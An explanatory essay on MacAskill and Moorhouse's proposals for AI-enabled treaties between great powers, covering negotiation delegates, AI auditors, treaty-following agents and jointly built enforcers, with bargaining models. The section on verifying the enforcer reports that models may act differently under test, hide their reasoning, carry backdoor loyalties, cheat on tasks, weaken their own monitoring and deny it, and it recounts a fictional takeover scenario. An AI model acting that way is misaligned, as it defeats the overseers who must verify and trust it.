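# MacAskill and Moorhouse on AI-enabled treaties and credible commitments

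## Why states struggle to bind themselves, and what AI might change

Governments often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all, because none can be sure that the others will keep their promises. The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse have argued since 2025 that advanced AI could partly solve this problem. AI systems might find terms that human negotiators miss, check whether each side keeps to them, and perhaps make some breaches impossible. Both write for Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the world could handle AI more capable than people.

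MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument starts from the forecast, made in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the total work AI systems can do grows roughly 25-fold a year. This is because the computing power for running AI increases about 2.5 times a year, and each unit of it does about ten times as much work as the year before. This growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, the total rises sharply. They call the period that follows an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over research and decades of progress happen in years or months. They expect it to bring new weapons, more durable autocracies and a scramble for resources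 in space.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some problems, such as the search for new drugs, can be left to a future superintelligent AI, if it does what people want. They don't think this works for problems that arrive before the AI that could solve them, or where a chance to act closes early. They doubt that superintelligence would much shorten treaty negotiations, which can take years, because these would still depend partly on how fast human officials and institutions work. They calculate that at ten times the historical speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

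### The commitment problem

The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a company benefits from being open to lawsuits. Nobody would lend to a firm, or sign a contract with it, if no court could make it keep its promises. States lack this advantage. No court can force the United States or China to keep a treaty, so a treaty between them lasts only as long as each prefers keeping it to breaking it.

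The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that the lack of a higher authority does not by itself explain why bargaining fails. War destroys things that both sides value, so some peaceful division should always suit both better than fighting. Fearon found two reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and has a motive to bluff. They may also be unable to commit to a bargain that both want.

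A small example shows how the second of these works. Two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 from a war and would rather split the territory evenly. But suppose in five years A will have a 90% chance of winning. A could then expect 80 from a war, and B would have to settle for 20 at most. A can promise today that it will never reopen the question, and may even mean it, but B has no reason to believe the promise. B may therefore fight now for an expected 40, although both would prefer a lasting even split.

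An intelligence explosion could shift power in this way, and faster than any past change. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if the United States began to pull clearly ahead, China might have a reason to use force while it still could. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the race for superintelligence, also treats the commitment problem as the more serious of Fearon's two causes of war.

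MacAskill and Moorhouse's remarks on treaties are scattered through passages on competition, abundance and the design of AI systems, rather than collected in one chapter. They can be sorted by the obstacle they address. States have to agree on terms that suit them all, find out whether the others comply (verification), and make a breach impossible or not worthwhile (enforcement).

MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a ban on biological weapons. They think all major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops such weapons, but a ban is very hard to verify and enforce. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports this view. It opened for signature in 1972 and most countries have joined it, so acceptable terms have existed for half a century. Yet the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons programme. The convention has no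 inspectorate, and talks on a system of inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly because it was concerned that inspectors would expose defence work and its companies' trade secrets.

### Finding terms

In other negotiations, even finding terms is hard. A treaty with twenty clauses, each with three possible settings, has about 3.5 billion versions, and human delegations can discuss only a handful of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect huge numbers of AI "brokers" and "matchmakers" to search for deals that nobody would otherwise notice. They also expect AI diplomats to settle deals that now fail because negotiating takes too much time and effort or because each side withholds information.

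Forethought's later *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) describes how such a negotiation might work. Each party briefs an AI delegate, which reads background documents and asks questions until it can predict how that party would rank the possible outcomes. The delegates then talk to a neutral mediating system run by someone both sides trust. The system looks for packages that both would accept, and each delegate brings back a proposal with an analysis of how hard it would be to get more. According to the sketch, a party will sometimes still gain by misleading the mediator. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result about a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private. When a deal may or may not be worth making, no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. AI brokers could therefore reduce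 Fearon's problem of private information but not eliminate it.

Sometimes a party cannot ask for what it wants without revealing a weakness. Suppose state A's missile-warning radar doesn't cover one stretch of ocean. A would concede a lot for a promise that B's submarines will stay out of that stretch. B rarely sends them there and would want little in return. But A doesn't dare ask, because the request would reveal the gap to B.

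For cases like this, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that each government send an AI delegate into a sealed computer to negotiate. A's delegate describes the radar gap, and B's delegate lays out B's patrol plans. If they agree on terms, the computer releases the terms and erases everything else. If they don't, the two governments learn only that no agreement was reached. Some information may still escape through the deal itself, since B's analysts would wonder why a clause closes a single stretch of ocean. The delegates would have to disguise that clause, perhaps by closing several stretches to both navies, but each extra closure would further restrict where the navies could operate.

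Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, model a similar scheme for inventors who must show an idea to investors before the investors will pay. Their sealed computer is a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that keeps a running program secret even from the machine's owner. An idea is worth ω with an investor's backing and only α·ω without it, where α lies between 0 and 1. An investor who sees the idea can take it without paying, so in an ordinary negotiation the inventor shows nothing and ends up with α·ω. Inside the sealed computer, the inventor's agent can show everything, because the computer deletes it all if the agents reach no deal. The two agents split the gain equally, which gives the inventor a share of (1 + α)/2. If the idea is worth 100 with backing and 40 without, the inventor gets 70 and the investor 30, compared with 40 and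 nothing in an ordinary negotiation. The model differs from the treaty case in that a successful deal gives the investor the idea, whereas treaty delegates would forget their governments' secrets whether or not they reached a deal.

### What each side must already trust

The scheme replaces trust in a rival with trust in a machine, and that trust has several parts. One is the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues recognise that someone may break into a chip, so they divide the secret among machines from different makers, *k* of whom would have to collude to steal it. If each maker's breach has a probability *p* of coming to light, and exposure costs each of them a penalty *C*, theft does not pay as long as the secret is worth no more than

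*k* · *C* · (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

With three makers and a 50% chance of catching each, the ceiling is 21 times the penalty. That may be enough for a commercial secret. The formula is harder to apply between great powers, because a chip maker might be acting on its own government's orders, and then nobody could collect the penalty. The machine was supposed to make up for the lack of an authority above states, but punishing those who tamper with it still requires one.

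Each government must also trust the model that negotiates for it to understand what the government wants, resist manipulation by the other delegate, and carry no hidden instructions from its developer. Accidental errors seem manageable. In the inventor's case, a cap on what the buyer's agent may spend and a minimum that the seller's agent will accept preserve most of the benefit. In one example from Stephenson and colleagues, where the most valuable idea is worth 1, the deal stays profitable for the buyer until errors reach 0.6 with the cap, compared with 0.4 without it. A government could set similar limits and keep the right to reject the final text. However, the calculation assumes that errors are random, and an adversary who had tampered with a delegate could cause errors that favored the adversary.

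To verify the deletion, both sides can read the program beforehand and check that it erases its memory. The processor can then issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. But an attestation does little to rule out a probe attached to the chip, or patterns in its power use that leak what it is computing. Stephenson and colleagues list such attacks, and physical access to the machine, among the limits of their proposal.

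Even a perfectly secure machine would be useless if the delegates inside it withheld information. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models respond sensibly to evidence that their environment is secure. Ten models played an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions, across ten inventions and 2,000 runs, and another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. Agents told they were outside a secure environment averaged 0.30, while those told without proof that they were inside one averaged 0.45. Adding an attestation that confirmed this claim barely changed the average (0.47), but adding one that contradicted it lowered the average to 0.09.

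The averages hide large differences between models. A valid attestation more than doubled disclosure by Claude Sonnet 4.6 but cut GPT-4o's by about 71%. The models reacted consistently to signs of danger but erratically to proof of safety, which a delegate that forgets depends on. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which players win by making and breaking alliances, AI players who could negotiate confidentially formed fewer and weaker alliances than players who could not. This contradicted the prediction that secrecy would produce more deals, though Bottazzi and Park suspect that the players did not grasp that they were safe. Disclosure is also only a proxy for what a model believes about its surroundings, and newer models may be better at interpreting evidence about them.

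### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

For verification, MacAskill and Moorhouse point to what they call privacy-preserving surveillance. The broader idea is called structured transparency. The parties agree in advance which questions an inspection may answer and design it to reveal nothing else. A human inspector in a vaccine plant will inevitably learn how the plant works and may report it back home. An AI inspector could in principle read every record in the building, answer one question and then delete the records from its memory.

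Forethought's sketches describe a procedure for this. The two sides jointly engage an AI auditor and write down the questions it must answer. The auditor goes through the inspected side's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both sides, along with how confident it is that it had proper access and that nobody tried to mislead it. Under a bioweapons ban, the auditor might examine orders for synthetic DNA, equipment purchases and fermentation tank logs to determine whether any site is growing pathogens in quantities that no medical purpose explains.

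The weak point is that a state could hide cheating by giving the auditor forged logs or leaving a laboratory off the list. Forethought proposes an auditor that investigates actively, and perhaps one day robots that visit sites and interview staff, because a deception is harder to keep consistent the more freely the auditor can look around. There is also a political difficulty if the auditor reports a violation and then deletes the evidence, because the accused state can deny everything and its accuser has no evidence to show its allies.

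Some future treaties will concern AI systems themselves, and MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that model specs could help with these. A model spec is a developer's written statement of how its AI system should behave, including in rare emergencies. One of their examples is how sure the system must be before it refuses a president's order that may violate the constitution. A spec that settled such cases would help the developer's own country and inform rivals. A government that knew how a foreign system would act in almost every situation could judge how dangerous it was, and would have less need to assume the worst. For example, a spec might state that the system will not help design a pathogen, whoever gives the order.

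MacAskill and Moorhouse add the condition that somebody has to verify that the AI system follows its spec. A published spec is little evidence of how a model behaves under pressure, and no evidence that the model in a military data centre is the one the spec describes. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes an independent organisation that would test AI systems and hold developers to their own specs. Its tests would show how commercial models behave under pressure. To verify a military model, a rival state would need access that no government now grants.

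### Which of these tools exist

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *AI Tools for Existential Security* that people worried about catastrophic risks should speed up tools of this kind instead of waiting for the market to supply them. The two are colleagues of MacAskill and Moorhouse, and their paper appeared within days of the latter's 2025 paper. Their list of tools includes automated negotiation, treaty verification and structured transparency. Much of their case rests on timing. When AI improves quickly, a few months' gain could mean that a tool for checking an arms agreement arrives before the weapon that makes the agreement urgent. They recommend work such as collecting training data, building tests of negotiating skill and preparing institutions to adopt the tools, and they suggest that about 30% of people in the field of existential risk should already be doing work of this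 sort.

Some of the components already exist. Chip makers sell processors with trusted execution environments, and leading AI companies publish specs for their models. Researchers have built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine (2024), which helps groups find statements their members can endorse. According to Forethought's sketches, language models can already perform basic versions of most steps in arbitration, from extracting the terms of a contract to explaining a ruling.

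The tools that a treaty between rival powers would need are still proposals. The sketches say that the security for high-stakes automated negotiation does not exist yet, and that nobody has worked out how to make a delegate serve its principal's real interests rather than flatter the principal. Of their six technologies, they rank confidential monitoring as the least achievable with present systems, and they suggest starting with financial audits and supply chains, where mistakes do less harm. They also expect diplomats to adopt such tools more slowly than businesses. Both publications warn that the tools could help conspirators as well as governments.

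Nearly all of this work concerns finding terms and checking compliance. A flawless auditor would have exposed the Soviet programme but could not have shut it down. For enforcement, MacAskill and Moorhouse look to other ideas, including "treaty bots" and automated armies that cannot break an agreement.

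## The case for sharing power before anyone has won

A treaty about the intelligence explosion itself would need enforcing most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise each other, before either has superintelligent AI, that the winner of the race will respect the loser's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think both governments have reason to want this. They argue that a guarantee of 20% of all power and resources is worth more to a state than a 20% chance of controlling everything. The favourite gains too, because when the total is very large, a guaranteed 80% of it is much better than an 80% chance of getting it all and a 20% chance of getting nothing.

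Both comparisons assume that each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before. A state that controlled a fifth of a vastly richer world could make its people safe and wealthy, and controlling the other four fifths would add comparatively little. Economists call a state with these preferences risk-averse, meaning it will accept less on average in return for certainty.

States have to make this deal before any of them has won, because a state that already controls everything has no motive to share control. In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse compares the deal to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before lightning strikes the house. Treaties can take years to negotiate even with AI help, so governments would have to start while the outcome is still open. MacAskill and Moorhouse see the same pattern within countries.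 Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but people who later come close to such power will resist limits on it.

They call this condition a veil of ignorance. The philosopher John Rawls made the phrase famous in 1971 with a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls thought these people would choose rules that protect whoever ends up worst off. The economist John Harsanyi had argued in 1955 that they would maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Moorhouse thinks early deals would only partly resemble such choices, since the United States and China already know a lot about their relative strength.

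A believable promise to share power could also slow the race. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that trailing countries might agree to let the leader keep its lead if they trusted it to share power afterwards, and that the leader could then go slowly through the most dangerous period.

### A model of the bargain

Moorhouse's 2026 paper contains a small bargaining model. Without a deal, either the United States or China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could take control of nearly all power and resources. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1. The United States wins with probability *p* and China with probability 1 − *p*, and both governments agree on the value of *p*.

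The value, or utility, to each government of having *r* units is log10(*r*). One unit has a utility of 0, 10 units a utility of 1, 100 units a utility of 2, and 10,000 units a utility of 4. Going from 10 units to 100 therefore adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

If the United States races, it gets a utility of 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is 4*p*. Its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it values as much as this gamble, is the amount whose logarithm is 4*p*, or 10^(4*p*) units. China's certainty equivalent is 10^(4(1 − *p*)) units. At even odds, both are 10², or 100 units. Each side would therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to an even chance of 10,000, even though the gamble yields about 5,000 on average.

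Any deal that gives each side more than its certainty equivalent suits both. The surplus is what remains of the total after each has received that minimum:

10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*))

The table shows how the surplus changes with the odds. Moorhouse gives the figure for every case except 80%, where it follows from the same formula.

| US chance of winning | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Surplus |
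|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The 80% row matches the comparisons in the 2025 paper. If the United States took 8,000 units and China 2,000, the United States would get about five times its minimum and China more than 300 times its own.

An even split gives each side 5,000 units, which have a utility of about 3.7. The United States prefers this to racing when 4*p* is below 3.7, which means its chance of winning, *p*, is below about 92.5%. By the same reasoning, China prefers it when *p* is above about 7.5%. Outside this range the two can still agree, but only on unequal terms. At 99%, the United States would demand at least 91% of the total, and China would accept as little as about 0.01%.

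Moorhouse also gives reasons for outsiders to want such a deal. A single autocrat who won everything could impose narrow values on the whole future, and nobody could leave. With two systems, people could compare them, and groups with different values could trade, each giving way on what mattered less to it.

### The cost of waiting

Moorhouse argues that a government that is behind should want a deal now rather than wait in case its luck changes. Since *p* is both sides' best estimate, neither can expect it to rise or fall. If they expected the US chance to rise, they would already have raised *p*. News will still move *p* up or down, but these movements cancel out on average.

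Their effects on the surplus do not cancel out. The surplus peaks at even odds and falls more steeply as *p* nears 0 or 1 (the curve is concave). A move away from even odds therefore lowers the surplus more than an equal move towards them raises it. Suppose the US chance is 80% today and will be either 70% or 90% next year, with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today. Next year it will be either 9,353 or 6,016, which averages 7,685, a fall of 724 units.

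The leader may still want to hold out. If the two sides always divide the surplus evenly, the United States would get 5,789 units in this example by making a deal today and an average of 6,148 by waiting. Waiting would reduce China's share from 4,211 to an average of 3,852. Moorhouse proposes that China offer the United States a larger share now to compensate it for not waiting.

The numbers in this example are not Moorhouse's, but they illustrate how much room there is for such an offer. The United States would value next year's uncertain deal as much as a guaranteed 6,091 units, and China would value it as much as a guaranteed 3,759. Both would therefore prefer a deal today that gave the United States between 6,091 and 6,241 units. That range is only 1.5% of the total, so waiting a year loses little if a deal is certain to follow. The much greater danger is that one side wins in the meantime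 and no deal follows. Delay also has benefits that the model omits, such as time to work out what a good agreement would contain.

### Changing the assumptions

Much of the surplus comes from assuming that utility is logarithmic. The calculations below, which are not in the 2026 paper, keep Moorhouse's set-up and change one assumption at a time. If utility is linear, so that 10,000 units are worth exactly twice as much as 5,000, an 80% chance of winning is worth about 8,000 guaranteed units and a 20% chance about 2,000. Together the two sides then demand all the available units, so neither gains from a deal.

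A square-root function, which Moorhouse uses in a simpler example, lies between these two cases. At even odds each side would demand 2,550 units, leaving a surplus of about 4,900, half as much as with the logarithm. Both sides would accept an even split only if the US chance of winning was between about 30% and 70%.

States with linear utility could still gain from a deal if the race itself were destructive, as war is in Fearon's argument. If racing carried a 10% risk of leaving both sides with nothing, a deal would save about 1,000 units for them to divide.

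Moorhouse also assumes that the two governments agree on the odds. With logarithmic utility, they can disagree substantially and still find a split that satisfies both. If each thought it had an 80% chance of winning, each would demand 1,585 units, leaving 6,830. But if each put its own chance above about 92.5%, each would demand more than half, and no split would satisfy both. Such overconfidence is possible because each government hides its best systems from the other, and officials and companies that want funding have reason to tell their own government that it can win.

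The people who would sign the deal may not value resources logarithmically, as the model assumes. That assumption seems reasonable for a cautious government but poor for an ambitious ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite theoretical arguments that as people get richer, they will pay a growing share of their wealth to avoid catastrophic losses. But a ruler who cares mainly about outranking a rival gains little from an increase in total resources. One who hopes to spread an ideology to as many star systems as possible might value ten times the resources about ten times as much, and Moorhouse notes that some people do have moral aims whose value grows roughly linearly with resources. A leader who will lose office without a victory also has little to lose by gambling. However, leaders whose countries lost everything could lose their freedom or their lives, which is a strong reason to take a guaranteed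 share.

### How even the odds are, and how much a winner would take

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Dan Wang's November 2026 Hoover Institution essay, *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven. The US lead in models is much smaller, at a few months according to Parrack and six to nine months according to Wang.

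Parrack, who also works at Forethought, considers compute the more important advantage, because it allows faster research as AI takes over more of the work. But Parrack estimates that a leading American lab with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast.

These ratios are not odds of winning, because Parrack warns that China could erase much or all of the American lead overnight by stealing models or by distillation (training its own models on the outputs of American ones). The compute available to a single project may also matter more than a country's total. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put Google's share of the world's advanced compute at about 15%, OpenAI's at 5–10% and that of the Chinese company DeepSeek at barely 1%, but argued that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better. The United States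 is the favourite on this evidence, but it is unclear by how much. In Moorhouse's model, being the favourite would give it a stronger claim to more than half, but both sides would still gain from a deal.

The model also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a country might come to dominate the others without fighting them if it reached the resources of space first, since the Earth intercepts only about two-billionths of the Sun's output. A reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* summarises a related economic argument. If larger economies grow at faster rates, a power that starts with more than half of all resources and does not trade will own a growing share of them.

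Moorhouse's later work suggests that at least one route to total victory is unlikely to succeed. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) examine whether a country could keep its rivals on the ground, for example by using interceptors in orbit to destroy their rockets at launch. They put the chance that this leads to a decisive strategic advantage at about 5%. They give about 85% to a large lead that a well-resourced rival could still overcome, and about 10% to space reflecting the balance of power on Earth. These estimates do not cover other routes, such as a sudden military breakthrough. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar doubt about military power, asking how a marginal lead in AI models would turn into domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter.

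A less complete victory would weaken the case for a deal. If the winner got 9,000 units and the loser kept 1,000, each side would demand at least 3,000 units instead of 100, assuming logarithmic utility and even odds. The surplus would fall from 9,800 to 4,000. Both sides would prefer an even split only if the US chance of winning was between about 27% and 73%. However, a loser with 1,000 units might still be able to retaliate, which would make an agreement easier to uphold.

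### The reason to break the deal later

Moorhouse's model shows that both governments would want a deal, but not that either would keep it. Suppose they agree to an even split when each is equally likely to win, and either can break the agreement and resume racing. If the US chance of winning later rises above 92.5%, the United States will prefer racing to its guaranteed 5,000 units. With square-root utility, that threshold falls to about 70%. If the United States becomes certain to win, it will give up 5,000 units by keeping the agreement.

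Moorhouse recognises this problem. States often keep treaties because breaking them would bring sanctions and damage their reputation, but neither matters much to a state that is about to overpower everyone who could punish it. This is Fearon's commitment problem again. Unless something could still bind the United States after it won, China would have no reason to stop racing in exchange for a promise of 5,000 units.

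## How AI systems might enforce a treaty between great powers

A treaty to share power is at risk whenever one side could gain by breaking it. One approach is to prevent that situation from arising. In the 2026 paper for Forethought, Moorhouse suggests that the United States and China could agree to grow in proportion, so that each always keeps roughly its agreed share of power. If one grew too fast or seized resources outside its share, the other would retaliate.

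### Growing in step

This would turn one enormous promise into a long series of small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that cooperation is worth 5 a year to each state. A state that cheats gets 8 in the first year, but then its rival retaliates and it gets 2 in every later year. Cheating therefore gains it 3 once and loses it 3 a year from then on, so a state will keep the deal if it values each year at least half as much as the year before. If the rival takes five years to notice, the cheating state gains 3 in each of those years, and a state will keep the deal only if it values each year at least 87% as much as the year before. If five years are enough to win outright, the deal fails however patient the states are, because nobody can retaliate afterwards.

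Moorhouse compares the idea to the SALT and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals and checked each other's missiles with satellites and inspectors on the ground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 also restricted defences, so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other and had less reason to attack. Moorhouse infers that two AI powers might each want the other to be able to disable their systems. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed a version of this idea in 2025, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Such a balance can end when one side withdraws, as the United States did from the 1972 treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

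States would find it harder to maintain a balance in AI than in missiles. Moorhouse worries that a state could secretly amass the technology it needed to break away. A small lead would also widen by itself if larger economies grew faster. In a simple case where an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, a 10% lead becomes 83% by the time the smaller economy has grown fivefold. To keep the original ratio, the leader would have to restrain its own growth more and more.

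### Machines that refuse to break a treaty

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested a more direct method in 2025. Two nations could restrict their automated militaries to actions the treaty allows, and let each other verify the restriction. A general could still order an attack on the treaty partner, but the drones would not carry it out.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, describes how such a machine might reason. It builds on a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues for "law-following AI", meaning agents that serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent would obey its government unless an order would breach a named treaty. Before accepting a goal or taking a step, the agent would look for clauses that might apply and interpret them, if necessary by consulting the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty. It would then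 estimate the probability that the action would breach the treaty, and refuse if that was above an agreed limit. To save computing power, it might do the full analysis only in doubtful cases.

According to the article, even an honest government would want such agents. A loyal but lawless AI agent might break a treaty without orders because the breach helped its government. Rivals could not tell whether the government had ordered the breach and might assume it had, so a government that meant to keep its word would struggle to prove it.

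AI models already interpret treaties fairly well. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, and the judges gave them average to superior scores. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct way to identify a rule of customary law and then fail to use it. Models that have learned to please their users may also favour readings that suit the government using them, so American and Chinese agents could reach opposite conclusions about the same clause.

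Even an AI system that interprets a treaty perfectly can refuse only the orders it receives. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one deadly, insect-sized drone for each person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar, so a state could hide a second army that no treaty restricted. Refusing orders also does little to stop breaches that don't require soldiers. If a country became dominant by reaching space resources first, its army's refusal to attack would not make the country hand over the share it had promised.

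### Automatic reprisals and penalties

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe when carrying it out would hurt the state that made it. After a devastating surprise attack, the surviving leaders might gain nothing by striking back, and an attacker could count on that. Moorhouse suggests each side could hand the decision to AI systems that would retaliate anyway. The Soviet Union built a crude version, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack destroyed the leadership. Moorhouse expects AI to be far more precise, answering a small breach with a small reprisal.

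The drawback of making retaliation unstoppable is that nobody could stop the system from acting on a false alarm. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of incoming American missiles, judged it to be an error and reported it as one. An automated system would have to make that judgement itself. If it was wrong, the other side's system would treat its reprisal as a breach and retaliate in turn.

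Moorhouse also suggests that a state could give AI systems the power to damage the state itself if it broke the treaty. The damage would have to be enormous. If the treaty promised an even split, and a state was certain to win everything by breaking it, the penalty would have to destroy more than half of the state's winnings to deter it. Such a powerful system would attract hackers, and a government planning to break the treaty would try to disable it first.

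### A jointly built enforcer

Two states could build AI systems that enforce a treaty on them both, instead of each state binding itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such systems "treaty bots", third parties that verifiably enforce an agreement between two others. In Moorhouse's 2026 version, the United States and China jointly create an impartial military controlled by AI systems that are bound to the treaty.

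This enforcer could be weaker than the two states combined, as long as it could tip the balance between them. If one state had 60 units of military strength and the other 40, an enforcer with more than 20 could side with the weaker state and together they would outmatch the stronger one. But the enforcer would have to grow as the states grew, so both would have to keep supplying it with weapons and computing power. A state that wanted to escape the treaty could begin by finding reasons to delay its contributions.

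According to Moorhouse, nobody has managed to build a world police force of this kind because capturing or influencing a force strong enough to matter would become the most valuable prize in politics. Human commanders have nationalities and careers, and a government can bribe or threaten them. Moorhouse thinks this would matter much less for AI commanders, because their motivations would be jointly designed and could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify.

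The two powers could also integrate in ways that are hard to reverse. Moorhouse describes how European countries merged their trade policy and competition rules, and many merged their currencies, partly to make war between them less thinkable. Goldstein and Salib proposed in 2025 that rival powers jointly develop frontier AI, which would leave neither with a separate project to race with. This works only if neither runs a second project in secret. The host of the shared data centres could also seize them, unless the partners divided the equipment so that neither half was useful alone. Integrated states can also still separate, as the United Kingdom did when it accepted the drawbacks of leaving the European Union and left in 2020.

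### Verifying the enforcer

If an AI enforces a treaty, each side has to verify the AI instead of its rival's conduct. It has to know that the system it inspected is the one now running. An attestation from a secure chip would help, but inspectors couldn't use it to detect another system in a building they have never seen. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests publishing the agents' instructions and model specs, but that wouldn't expose a hidden system either.

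Each side also has to know that the system has no hidden loyalty, and reading its program is not enough to establish this. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights adjusted in training, and an inspector can understand very little from them. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is based on the view that nobody can predict with any certainty how such a model would act in situations unlike its training.

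*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could stress-test agents until both were satisfied with how the agents interpreted the treaty. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In some experiments, penalising a model for openly reasoning about misbehaviour taught it to hide that reasoning. A developer could also plant a loyalty that stayed inactive until the system received a secret phrase, which inspectors would be very unlikely to guess.

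Joint design, which Moorhouse relies on, would help with some of this, because engineers from both countries could watch the training from the beginning for signs that the other team was planting something. Joint design would not help if the system acquired aims that neither country wanted. In one ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* (2025), an American and a Chinese AI jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, which both governments expect to keep the peace. Both AIs secretly have aims their makers did not intend. They design Consensus-1 to serve those aims, and it later exterminates humanity. The scenario is fiction, but governments that needed superhuman AI to design their enforcer would have the same difficulty checking the work.

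Present systems are far from tamper-proof. In tests for Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published in December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, that one of them then falsely denied it, and that the company has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

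### How reliable enforcement has to be

An enforcer can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. Moorhouse's model gives a rough idea of how often it could fail, although the following calculation is not in the 2026 paper. Suppose, with the same logarithmic utility as before, that an even split holds with probability *q*, and that a betrayed side ends up with 1 unit, which has a utility of 0. The 5,000 units in the deal have a utility of about 3.7, so the deal is worth 3.7*q*. Racing is worth 4*p* to a side that wins with probability *p*. That side prefers the deal when

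*q* > 4*p* / 3.7

In this model, a side with even odds of winning would accept a deal that had more than about a 54% chance of holding. A side with a 90% chance of winning would need more than about 97%, while its rival would need only 11%. Giving the favourite a larger share helps only a little. With 9,000 of the 10,000 units it would still need 91%, and no share could bring the required probability below its chance of winning.

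The requirement is so strict because every failure in this example is a betrayal in which the victim loses nearly everything. If inspectors always caught a breach early, and the two sides then went back to racing at their old odds, the favourite would lose nothing by trying an even split, however unreliable the enforcer was. Detecting a breach early may therefore be more valuable than punishing it severely afterwards.

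Moorhouse notes that the mechanisms could work together. If two mechanisms each had an 84% chance of holding, either was enough to save the deal, and their failures were independent, the deal would have a more than 97% chance of surviving. But if both relied on similar AI models, a flaw in those models could defeat both at once.

In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse called making such commitments credible "very challenging", but said that AI could help. A year later, after going through the mechanisms, Moorhouse was "fairly unsure" whether such a high-stakes deal would be possible, but "more hopeful than not". Moorhouse also thinks that the most promising mechanisms might seem too strange or untested to the leaders who would have to adopt them, even if they would work in theory.

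In Moorhouse's model, an early deal is better. But signing early makes this problem worse, because people will have less experience with the AI systems meant to enforce the treaty.

### Halting AI instead of sharing its benefits

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute designed their draft treaty so that nobody has to trust an advanced AI. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

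Enforcement would begin with intelligence agencies and police locating existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and monitor how their owners used them. It could sanction countries that refused to cooperate and, as a last resort, disrupt their AI projects. Since the halt would come before either great power had a decisive lead, these penalties would still hurt a state that cheated.

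Chips are easier to inspect than an AI's motives, but the limit would not be easy to police. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could reach 10^24 operations in about a month. As algorithms improve, developers can also train more capable models with the same amount of computing. The draft therefore also bans some research, and inspectors would have to rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban.

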